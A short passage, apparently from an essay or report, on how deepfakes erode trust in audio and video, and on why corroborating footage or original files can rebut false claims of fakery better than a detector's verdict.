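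There is some evidence that people are becoming more suspicious in general. *After Deception*, a 2024 study by Weikmann, Greber and Nikolaou cited by PA Consulting, found that people who knew they had been exposed to deepfakes came to trust audio and video less, and were less confident that they could spot a fake. Müller and Choong's listeners had also become worse at recognising real voices. Neither result shows that detectors cause the suspicion, since deepfakes alone could explain it, but a campaign that told people to check everything might add to it.

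A good detector could help answer a false claim that a recording is fake, but other evidence will often help more. If a bystander films a police officer hitting a man, and the officer says the video is AI-made, the original file on the bystander's phone and a second person's footage from across the street would be more convincing than a detector's finding that the video is real.
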